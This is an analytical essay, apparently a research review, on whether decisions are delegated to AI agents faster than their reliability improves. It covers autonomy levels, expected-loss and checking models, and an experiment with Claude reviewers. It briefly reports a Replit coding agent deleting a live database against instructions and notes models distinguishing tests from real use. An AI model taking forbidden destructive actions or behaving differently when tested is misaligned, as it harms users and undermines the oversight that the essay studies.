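# Whether decisions are handed to AI systems faster than their reliability improves

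## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision or take an action that a person otherwise would. Companies, hospitals, governments and armed forces delegate more to AI systems as the systems improve. People disagree about whether delegation is increasing faster than the systems' reliability.

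Suppose a programmer reads and approves every command a coding assistant proposes before it runs. One command in fifty is bad. The programmer catches most of these, and the rest damage a working copy of the code that takes a minute to restore. A year later, an updated version of the assistant makes an error once in five hundred commands, but the programmer has stopped reading them, and the assistant now has the password to the live database of customer records. Errors are ten times rarer, but a single one can destroy the records. Something similar has happened. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

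The claim under examination, which generalises from that contrast, is that the stakes of delegated decisions grow faster than reliability, so total damage from mistakes rises even as mistakes become rarer. The stakes of a decision are the size of the loss if it is wrong, including whether anyone can undo it. Total damage is the expected loss, which is the number of decisions times the chance of error times the average loss per error.

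The claim is partly factual and partly evaluative. Total damage could rise simply because people use good systems more, just as road deaths can rise when each mile becomes safer but people drive many more miles. That increase would not show that anyone had delegated too early. The evaluative part needs separate evidence that people hand over decisions before anyone has demonstrated the reliability those decisions require.

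### Capability, reliability and validation

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and developers usually measure it as the share of test tasks the system completes. Reliability is how consistently and predictably the system performs in real conditions, and how bad its failures are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more loosely, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Rabanser and colleagues drew a more detailed definition from engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control. They ask whether a system behaves the same way when run twice, whether its performance declines gradually when conditions change, whether it can detect when it is likely to fail, and how severe the consequences of failure are.

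None of those questions can be answered from an average success rate. Two agents might each complete 90 tasks out of 100. One fails on the same ten tasks every time, all involving foreign currencies, and its user soon learns to do those by hand. The other fails on a different ten each time, so its user has to check all hundred. The two agents are equally capable, but only the first saves its user much work. The average also doesn't show how serious the failures are, since a badly formatted table and a deleted folder each count as one. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be very reliable within its limits.

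People also give more capable agents longer tasks, which contain more places to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and steps fail independently, a task of 20 steps succeeds about 82% of the time and a task of 100 steps about 37%. Real agents repair some of their own errors, so this calculation overstates the decline, but Bengio and colleagues report that failure rates rise with task length. A new system may therefore fail as often on the harder tasks it is given as an old system did on easier ones.

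Reliability and delegation can still rise together. Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, with fewer fabricated facts, and that commercial deployment had greatly increased as a result. Both sides of the dispute can use that finding. It suggests that organisations respond to reliability when they decide what to delegate, which is reassuring. But the claim describes this same mechanism, in which each improvement brings more use.

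Validation means testing a system under the conditions in which it will be used, to check that it is reliable enough for the decisions it will make. A test score cannot replace validation. Leading models pass medical examinations, yet in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real tasks, which makes any testing before release less reliable.

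Validation covers a system's use for a particular decision, so success at writing up clinical notes is no evidence that a system can diagnose illness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, writes that "capability does not equal appropriateness" and gives health care as an example. General-purpose AI saves clinicians time on paperwork, but people also consult the same systems for possible diagnoses, where a factual error can have serious consequences.

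### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving or watching each step. Engineers graded it long before AI agents existed. In "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000), the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens used a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. They applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so one system could be almost fully automatic in analysis and almost fully manual in action. Their criteria for choosing a level included the reliability of the automation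 and the consequences of a wrong action.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, presents a shorter scale for current agents, based on the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does alone | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Offers suggestions and help on demand | Plans and directs all the work |
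| 2 | Collaborator | Carries out its share of a joint plan | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works for long periods, asking for feedback | Comments, pauses the agent, requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Everything except blocked steps and actions that need a sign-off | Approves, rejects, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Everything | Reads the activity log or switches the agent off |

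An AI system has a "human in the loop" when a person must approve, or can stop, its actions. As the table shows, this can mean very different things. A level 4 user approves certain steps, while a level 5 user can only shut the whole agent down, perhaps after the damage is done. The levels differ in the amount of checking, the work a person does to find errors in a system's output before it takes effect. Even at level 4, users may do little real checking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have lost interest, and adds that an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. The essay therefore recommends level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, and level 1 for high-stakes work that demands expertise.

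The essay's main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a less capable one work unsupervised on a narrow task. If that is right, decisions pass to AI systems because somebody chooses a level of autonomy, well or badly, and not through technical progress alone. The essay also proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A change to the tools or the environment would require a new certificate, and one of the essay's examples is adding a tool that can manipulate a database. Under such a scheme, the coding assistant would have needed a new certificate when it received the password.

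### Three kinds of growth

"More delegation" can mean more decisions, higher stakes per decision, or fewer human checks. The coding assistant might run five thousand commands a day instead of fifty, all on a disposable copy. It might run the same fifty on the live database, or the programmer might stop reading the commands. Each change can raise total damage even if the assistant stays the same, but each needs a different measurement, and a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in another. A survey showing that twice as many firms use AI agents doesn't measure what those agents have the power to break.

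*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats the severity of failure and reversibility as separate properties of a task. Drafting an email is reversible, while sending one or deleting a database is not. A third property is verifiability, the difficulty and cost of confirming that the result is right. Software can check a formal mathematical proof, but checking open-ended research requires expensive human labour. How closely to monitor the work is a separate choice. Checks matter most when failure would be severe and the action is irreversible, because a check made afterwards is too late to prevent the harm.

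Checks on AI decisions can also weaken as the number of decisions grows, even if no one decides to remove them. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a span of control from management theory, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. For AI agents, it means the number a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. An office that goes from two agents per reviewer to forty still formally has a reviewer, but that person may no longer be able to check the agents' work reliably.

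The claim is about mistakes, in which a system fails at a legitimate task. Mistakes are different from misalignment, in which a system has goals that conflict with the intentions of its developers or users, and from misuse, in which a person uses a system to cause harm or hijacks it with hidden instructions. Those problems need different evidence. The three are not always easy to tell apart, but deleting a database against instructions counts here as a mistake unless there is evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal of its own.

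### The rival view

Many people worry instead that organisations delegate too little to AI. A hospital that keeps a good diagnostic system out of use until every doubt is resolved will find some cancers later than it could have. Databases of AI incidents will not include those patients, because nobody files an incident report about a system that was not in use. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. It also reports that AI assistance can cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings, and that laboratories in which AI runs the experiments have achieved more than ten times the data throughput in materials discovery.

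Supervision has drawbacks and does not always help. The Panel writes that a human reviewer at every step "does not automatically improve outcomes", and would reserve people for tasks with high uncertainty, heavy dependence on context or ethical judgement, and for those that no automatic check can yet verify. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that when the information is too complex for users to follow, they may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. People may also be too cautious about relying on automation. Tomašev and colleagues note that trust in automation can be fragile, and that people withdraw it quickly after an unexpected error. Someone who reacts that way to one vivid failure may go back to a manual method that fails more often.

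Any fair test of these views needs to use the person who would otherwise have decided as its baseline. Bengio and colleagues grant that human professionals also make mistakes, but say AI failures raise distinct concerns because of their potential scale, the difficulty of predicting them, and users' tendency to trust confident-sounding output. Scale complicates the comparison most, because a thousand agents built on one model may all make the same error in the same week, whereas the errors of a thousand clinicians would vary. An agent could therefore perform better than the average clinician and still do worse in the worst case, though Bengio and colleagues say that evidence of such correlated failures in deployed systems remains limited.

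The claim and its rival can both be true, the first of a careless software firm and the second of an overcautious hospital. They conflict only when applied to the same decision. The question then is whether delegating that decision would raise or lower total losses, including the losses from not delegating it.

### Who has raised the concern, and what evidence can show

Bodies with wide membership have raised this concern. Bengio and colleagues were advised by more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They hold that agents' failures can cause greater harm because people have fewer chances to intervene, and that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) released the *Preliminary Report* of its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the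 panel's first assessment. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel adds that agents "can cause loss and harm without an identifiable human in the loop", and that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. A month later *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and common while safety practices are immature and incidents are increasing.

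Together, these statements are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first assessment and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the Princeton researchers behind the reliability paper, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*. More importantly, the three documents describe a gap between capabilities and safeguards, but none estimates total damage over time, so they make the claim plausible without measuring it. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that acting early on thin evidence can entrench measures that do not work, and that keeping AI out of critical settings can forfeit its benefits.

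Firmer support has to come from other kinds of evidence, each with limits. Formal models can identify the conditions under which total loss rises as errors become rarer, or under which a firm gains by dropping its human reviewer, but measurement is needed to establish whether those conditions hold. Studies of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a safety measure makes an activity safer or makes it feel safer, show how much of a safety gain behaviour can cancel, but mostly in settings far from computing. Experiments on supervision can isolate automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of a system that usually works, and automation bias, the habit of following a system's advice over one's own judgement even when the advice is wrong. However, laboratory experiments cannot easily reproduce the months of trouble-free use that produce these habits in an office.

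Measurements of AI agents test the claim most directly, because researchers can track agents' reliability and the autonomy users grant them over the same period. Incident reports show that a failure can happen and how, but they rarely include the number of similar decisions that went well, so researchers usually cannot calculate an error rate from them. Clinical validation studies compare a developer's figures with the tool's performance in hospitals that already use it. Public inquiries and military accident investigations can reconstruct who knew what and when in far more detail than an outside researcher could, but they examine cases already known to have gone wrong. Research on organisations describes normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety rule because none has yet caused a disaster. Aviation certification, liability law, insurance and staged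 rollout provide evidence that delegation can wait for proof. In a staged rollout, an organisation expands a system's use in steps, taking each one only after seeing the results of the last.

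## Formal models of loss when errors become rarer and stakes grow

The expected loss is N × p × S, where N is the number of decisions, p is the chance of an error and S is the average loss per error. If N grows by a factor n, S grows by a factor s and p falls by a factor f, the expected loss changes by a factor of n × s / f. It therefore rises whenever the number of decisions and the stakes together grow by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

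If a company delegates 10,000 decisions a year to a system that errs in 1% of them, and each error costs $1,000, it loses $100,000 a year from 100 errors. If an upgrade then cuts the error rate to 0.1%, and the company delegates 100,000 decisions a year with $20,000 at stake in each, it still suffers 100 errors but loses $2 million. The tenfold increase in volume cancels the tenfold drop in the error rate, so the total loss rises twentyfold, in proportion to the stakes.

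*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) studies institutions such as patent offices, which must review whatever the public submits. If reviewers detect a share d of the errors, N × p × (1 − d) errors get through, and d falls when the volume exceeds what reviewers have time to check. If the company's reviewers caught 90 of the 100 errors before the upgrade and 50 after it, the errors that took effect would rise from 10 to 50. In Naito's model, when the reviewing work grows by 30% a year, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The model doesn't cover a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, because the number of patients limits the volume there.

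N and S also grow partly because p falls. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate the expected loss per decision by multiplying the chance of a failure by the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation and by the severity of that harm. In their model, the level of automation that minimises total cost rises as failures become rarer. A sensible organisation would therefore automate more after an upgrade, and whether its losses from errors rise or fall depends on how much more it automates.

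### The stakes ceiling

Delegating can be worthwhile even if it increases losses from errors, because it also saves the company money. Let Δc be the saving per decision, and Δp the amount by which the AI's error rate exceeds a person's. The net gain per decision is Δc − Δp × S, which is positive as long as the stakes S are below the stakes ceiling, S* = Δc/Δp. This assumes that an AI's error costs as much as a person's error on the same decision. If the AI errs no more often than the person, there is no ceiling.

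In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives the same quantity in minutes and calls it the break-even defect cost. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but leaves defects in three more tasks out of every hundred, it is worth using only when each defect takes under 600 minutes to deal with later.

If delegating saves $20 per decision, a fall in Δp from 1% to 0.1% raises the ceiling from $2,000 to $20,000. Suppose the company faces one decision with $1 at stake, one with $2, and so on, and delegates everything up to the ceiling. Before the upgrade, it delegates 2,000 decisions, saves $40,000 and loses about $20,000 to about 20 extra errors. Afterwards, it delegates 20,000 decisions, saves $400,000 and loses about $200,000, again to about 20 extra errors. Damage and net gain both grow tenfold. If the company had no decisions worth more than $2,000, the damage would instead fall to about $2,000.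 The company gains in both cases, but whether total damage rises depends on how many higher-stakes decisions the upgrade makes worth delegating.

More generally, a well-informed delegator who bears the losses gains on average from a more reliable system, because they can always refuse to delegate a decision when the expected losses outweigh the benefits. A related result, from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), is that an imperfect agent that can tackle more problems may be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can tackle fewer. Greater reliability can leave people worse off only if delegators overestimate it, the losses fall on someone else, or nobody can recover from the losses.

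Overestimating reliability becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. Suppose the true Δp is 0.1%, but a user believes it is 0.01%. The user will accept stakes of up to $200,000, and at that level will lose $200 on average to save $20. If Δp were about 1%, the same misjudgement of 0.09 percentage points would raise the maximum stake by less than a tenth.

An accurate average can mislead too, because AI systems may do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the best rule is to delegate a task only if the error on that task is below a threshold. Users who don't know the error for each task may delegate the wrong ones. But in the same model, an organisation that demands high confidence before delegating will delegate less than would be justified if it knew each task's error.

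When losses fall on other people, even a perfectly informed delegator will delegate at stakes that are too high. Someone who bears a tenth of the loss has a private ceiling ten times too high, so at a true Δp of 0.1% they too will delegate at stakes of up to $200,000. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes a worked example in which a worker saves effort by delegating but the institution has more to lose from failure, so delegation can be attractive to the worker and harmful to the institution. The example's parameters were chosen to make such effects visible, so it shows that the conflict is possible but not how common it is.

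Competition can also offset a safety gain. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models companies that compete to build powerful AI and can trade safety for performance. After a safety breakthrough, each company can accept more risk to beat its rivals, and this can cancel the whole benefit. In the model, total risk ends up higher than before only under two restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes that outcome as highly unlikely in practice. Companies already at the limit of achievable performance can't trade extra safety for more performance, so an improvement always reduces their risk. The model covers the chance of a disaster, and total losses from ordinary errors can behave differently, but it is still evidence against any general rule that safety gains backfire. How much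 of a safety gain people give back in practice has to be measured.

### Heavy tails, ruin and irreversible losses

The stakes ceiling compares average savings with average losses, so it is a poor guide for anyone whom a single loss can ruin. Suppose a firm's AI agent makes a million decisions a year, saves $20 on each, and on each runs an extra one-in-ten-million chance of losing $100 million. The stakes are well below the ceiling of $200 million, and the firm saves $20 million a year against an expected loss of $10 million. But if the firm has $60 million of capital and pays out the savings as they arrive, one such loss bankrupts it. The chance of that is about 10% in any year and 63% over ten years, and the firm's creditors bear the $40 million it cannot cover.

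Srivastava and Sah recount how, on 1 August 2012, a configuration error in newly installed software reactivated old code at the trading firm Knight Capital, and the system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, and another company later acquired it. They estimate that stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million and better testing to $45 million, but both figures rest on assumed probabilities. They also infer a 98% chance of failure per software deployment by treating one disaster as if it were the average outcome, so their numbers illustrate the formula but are weak evidence of Knight's true risk.

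Ruin is easier to overlook when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large losses make up much of the average. If 999 errors in 1,000 cost $100 and the other costs $10 million, the average error costs about $10,100. A company that has seen 100 errors has a 90% chance of having seen no $10 million error, in which case it would estimate the average at $100. If the chance of a loss above x falls no faster than 1/x, the average is infinite and no excess error rate above zero is low enough. Real losses have some upper limit, but with such a tail the average depends heavily on that limit, which perhaps nobody has observed.

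A company that can undo errors can delegate decisions, watch the results, and stop after the first few errors with little loss. If the first serious error is permanent, the company discovers the problem only when it suffers the full loss. Waiting then has value, and a company that expects better evidence next year may reasonably hold back even if delegation looks profitable today.

Errors can also build on one another. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the harm from each unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed, because later actions rely on earlier faulty ones. If the harm started at 80% of the cost of a review and stayed there, the cheapest policy would be to review nothing. When the harm rises as in the book's example, the cheapest policy leaves only 8% of actions unreviewed. The book presents this as a conceptual model and does not estimate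 it from data.

A mistake becomes catastrophic when a system acts faster than anyone can stop it, repeats the error across many decisions, and controls something that nobody can restore. Knight's software acted quickly and repeated its error, whereas a trader making the same mistake by hand would have had time to notice after a few orders. Under Srivastava and Sah's assumptions, the chance that a failure causes harm equals the chance that the faulty output takes effect, so quick detection and a working off switch can reduce losses even if accuracy stays the same. To kill thousands of people by mistake, the system would also need control over something physical, such as a power grid or drug doses across a health service.

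### How much evidence a low error rate needs

A delegator can estimate the error rate p by testing. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error, or about 47,000 trials if one error occurs.

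The rule and the stakes ceiling together determine how much evidence is needed for a decision. The table assumes a saving of $20 per decision and makes the conservative assumption that all of the AI's errors are extra errors.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Stakes ceiling | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | $200,000 | 30,000 |

When the stakes of a decision grow tenfold, so does the evidence needed to delegate it. A user who has seen a system make 1,000 decisions without an error can claim an error rate below 0.3%, which supports stakes of about $6,700. A system that errs once in 1,000 decisions has a 37% chance of producing such a run, so the run is weaker evidence than it may seem. Strictly, the count also restarts with each new version, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

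Showing by testing alone that failures are very rare takes an impractical number of runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that it would take about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. To show that they match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the report. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence before release. Some of that evidence can come only from use, after people have begun to delegate decisions.

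Better methods reduce the number of tests needed. If engineers can prove mathematically that a program is correct on all but a thousandth of its inputs, they need to sample only the remainder, and about three million runs are enough. Tests that target suspected weaknesses can also be far more informative than random ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that one trial of a procedure that flags 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts for a rare harm. Kaur finds existing tests adequate for common failures but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A system with no failures on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used test, could still have a failure rate of 0.57%.

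The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the system does not pass merely because it has learned to pass that kind of test, and that the trials are independent of one another. AI agents may not meet these conditions. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of coding agents and a second set of 950 agent runs. In both, taking earlier errors into account improved their predictions of errors, though the analysis was exploratory and the error labels in the coding logs were provisional. If errors cluster within sessions, 30,000 actions from a few hundred sessions amount to fewer than 30,000 independent trials.

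Someone must also notice the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, uses the rule of three but warns that detecting no harm does not mean there was none. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) explains that no useful limit on the probability of kinds of failure nobody has yet seen can be set before testing and hold for every system, because these failures may be spread over too many rare kinds. Its proposed method calculates a limit from the test results as they arrive, and testing stops once the limit is low enough.

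### The climber argument

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that safety measures can make AI more dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Without chalk she breaks a few bones, and with it she may die. Cappelen and colleagues published the argument in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. It has four premises:

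1. **Certain failure.** An AI safety failure will occur, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. **Common decency.** If one expects an action to make things worse, one should not take it.

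It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. The authors include misaligned and misused AI, but the premises could equally describe mistakes.

Optimists deny that failure is certain because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Mathematically, they could be right. If the chance of a failure is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that no failure ever happens is about 98%. Failure becomes certain in the long run if the yearly chance never drops below some fixed level above zero. Cappelen and colleagues argue for such a floor by pointing to "bottlenecks", the fallible people and devices through which every safety measure must work. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, and that even if safety and danger stay evenly matched on average, a temporary imbalance could be disastrous. These are plausible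 reasons to doubt the optimists, but they don't show that failure is certain. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne themselves examine ways humanity might survive, including a plateau in AI progress.

Mitigators reject the premise that failures get worse, because people can limit the damage when one comes. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation runs into the same bottlenecks, that nobody can reverse deaths, and that measures which delay failures may make them larger. They concede an exception for measures like handles fixed to a rock face, which make a climber less likely to fall and also give her something to grab if she does. Such handles could be worth having even if she climbs higher. Backups, spending limits and restricted permissions similarly limit the loss from an AI agent's failure (S), whatever happens to the probability of failure (p).

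Holists object to judging safety measures by the first failure alone. Some think people will learn from a failure, and others think the benefits along the way outweigh it. Cappelen and colleagues are sceptical of both arguments when the final loss is existential, but they accept the argument from benefits for aviation. They write that maintenance checklists may have led to larger aircraft and worse crashes, but that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh this harm. Most decisions delegated to AI are like aviation in that society can absorb the losses and weigh them against the gains.

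The comparison premise also fails for some safety measures. In an online forum discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' paper, one reader objected that the argument overlooks pausing AI development, a safety measure that does not help AI become more powerful. Another reader, who works on alignment methods, accepted that those methods were vulnerable to the criticism.

Whether a safety measure raises or lowers expected damage can depend on whether people stop delegating to AI after the first failure. Suppose a failure in year 1 does one unit of damage, a failure in year 2 does two units, and so on for ten years, and a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 10%. If the first failure ends delegation for good, the measure raises expected damage from 2.0 units to 3.0, as the argument predicts. If people carry on after each failure, it lowers expected damage from 27.5 units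 to 5.5. Ordinary mistakes seem to fit the second case, since people went on using coding agents after one deleted a live database in July 2025. A failure that killed 10,000 people might end delegation, but there is no precedent to judge by.

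## Economic models of checking and of removing the human reviewer

A company that delegates a decision to an AI system must also decide whether to pay someone to check the result. Suppose the system produces each decision for 5 cents, and a reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes checking it. The check costs $5, or 99% of the total. Dropping it would cut the cost per decision from $5.05 to 5 cents, while cheaper AI would save almost nothing. The reviewer can also check only 96 decisions in an eight-hour day, so any others have to wait. If customers cannot tell checked work from unchecked work, a rival that skips the review can charge nearly $5 less per decision.

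### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on the contrast between the cost to automate a task and the cost to verify the result. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is w × t / E, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time before an error becomes apparent, and E is the expert's experience. A compiler exposes some programming errors in milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment may take years to show, and the person who approved it remains responsible for it during that time.

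Experienced reviewers check faster, but their checks may not be cheaper. If wages rise with experience to the power 1.5, an expert with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much per hour, so each check costs twice as much.

A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the human wage, and verifies the output if that costs less than its verification budget. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call these the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect firms to use AI for these tasks anyway, because firms keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, but it does not give experts more time to verify the output.

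Automation can also reduce the supply of people who can check. Experts learn by doing routine work as juniors, and firms automate that work first. In the model, long-run experience is proportional to hours of real and simulated practice, so halving practice doubles the cost of every check if wages stay the same. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a related result by Singh and colleagues, in which people keep their skills only by working on cases where the AI fails. If skill grows and fades at equal rates, people must handle 91% of cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The effect disappears only if checking a correct output teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

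Firms could use AI to check AI instead. Catalini and colleagues warn that this makes verification look cheaper but leaves errors that both systems miss, so managers may think their checks work better than they do.

The theory depends on strong assumptions, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate it from data. They assume that unverified AI work adds nothing to useful output and that the cost of verification does not depend on how often the AI errs. In their model, a system that failed once in a million tasks would still need a human reviewer before its work had any value. They accept that better monitoring tools and simulated training could make verification cheaper. Only a model in which the error rate affects the decision can show when a firm can sensibly drop the reviewer.

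### How much checking pays for itself

Lijo's economic model of checking measures both work and losses in minutes. An AI draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, V minutes of checking find it with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. With κ = 5, five minutes of checking find 63% of errors and ten minutes find 86%, so each extra minute finds fewer errors than the last. An error takes R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and causes a later loss of c minutes if the worker misses it.

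The next minute of checking saves q × (c − R)/κ × exp(−V/κ) minutes on average. The worker should stop when this falls to one minute, and should not start if it is below one minute at the outset. Checking therefore pays only if the AI's error rate is above

q† = κ/(c − R).

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. When q is above q†, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†), and the share of drafts that go out with an error is q†.

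| AI's error rate | Minutes of checking per draft | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

When the error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the worker saves 17 minutes per draft, but just as many errors per draft go uncaught. If the worker uses the saved time to produce more drafts, total damage rises. The number of uncaught errors per draft falls only when the error rate drops below q†, and by then the worker has stopped checking.

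In this model, rising stakes alone cannot produce the growth in damage that critics of rapid delegation fear. By the same formulas, the expected loss from escaped errors is at most q† × c, about 5.1 minutes per draft here. If an escaped error causes ten times the loss, q† falls to about 0.083% and the limit is 5.0 minutes. A well-informed worker who bears the loss checks more when the stakes rise, so the average loss per draft never goes much above κ.

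A worker who overestimates the AI loses that protection. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the worker believes it is 1%. The worker checks for less than a minute, saves about 12 minutes of working time, and lets errors through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The harm from those errors outweighs the time saved, leaving the worker a net 33.5 minutes worse off per draft. A worker who overestimated the error rate tenfold would lose only about 7 minutes. A manager who measured only working time would judge the overconfident worker more efficient.

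Overconfidence does no harm once the true error rate q is below q†, because even a well-informed worker would not check. But q† falls as the stakes rise, so a worker who hands over more important work because of a good record may need to start checking again without realising it. Before stopping, the worker needs evidence that q is below q†, which in the example takes 352 checked drafts without an error.

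The finding that the escape rate stays constant depends on details of the model. If the worker stops at the first error found instead of reading to the end, the share of drafts that go out wrong rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time to 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time. The result on overconfidence is more general. Lijo proves that, however detection depends on checking time, a worker who believes the AI errs less often never checks more or lets fewer errors through.

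### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the economic model on an AI reviewer, one of Anthropic's Claude models. A smaller Claude model wrote briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the source of each figure. Lijo instructed the reviewer to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

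When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it checked either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change. Lijo then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was 30%. It checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. At the stated time values, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

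The experiment also produced evidence for dropping the review. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is under the 4.5% at which checking would be worthwhile. When the smaller model wrote the brief and the larger one reviewed it, the process took 3.2 times as long as when the larger model wrote the brief alone, and was no more accurate.

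Lijo used a single reviewer model and wrote the costs into its instructions, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The experiment also could not test whether escaped errors stay at q†, because nine lookups always exposed the planted error.

### Workers and employers with different losses

The worker in Lijo's model minimises the total cost of the work, but a real employee may care more about saving effort. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker chooses between working by hand, delegating and checking, and delegating without checking. The worker's gain or loss is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a small improvement in the AI can cause an abrupt switch.

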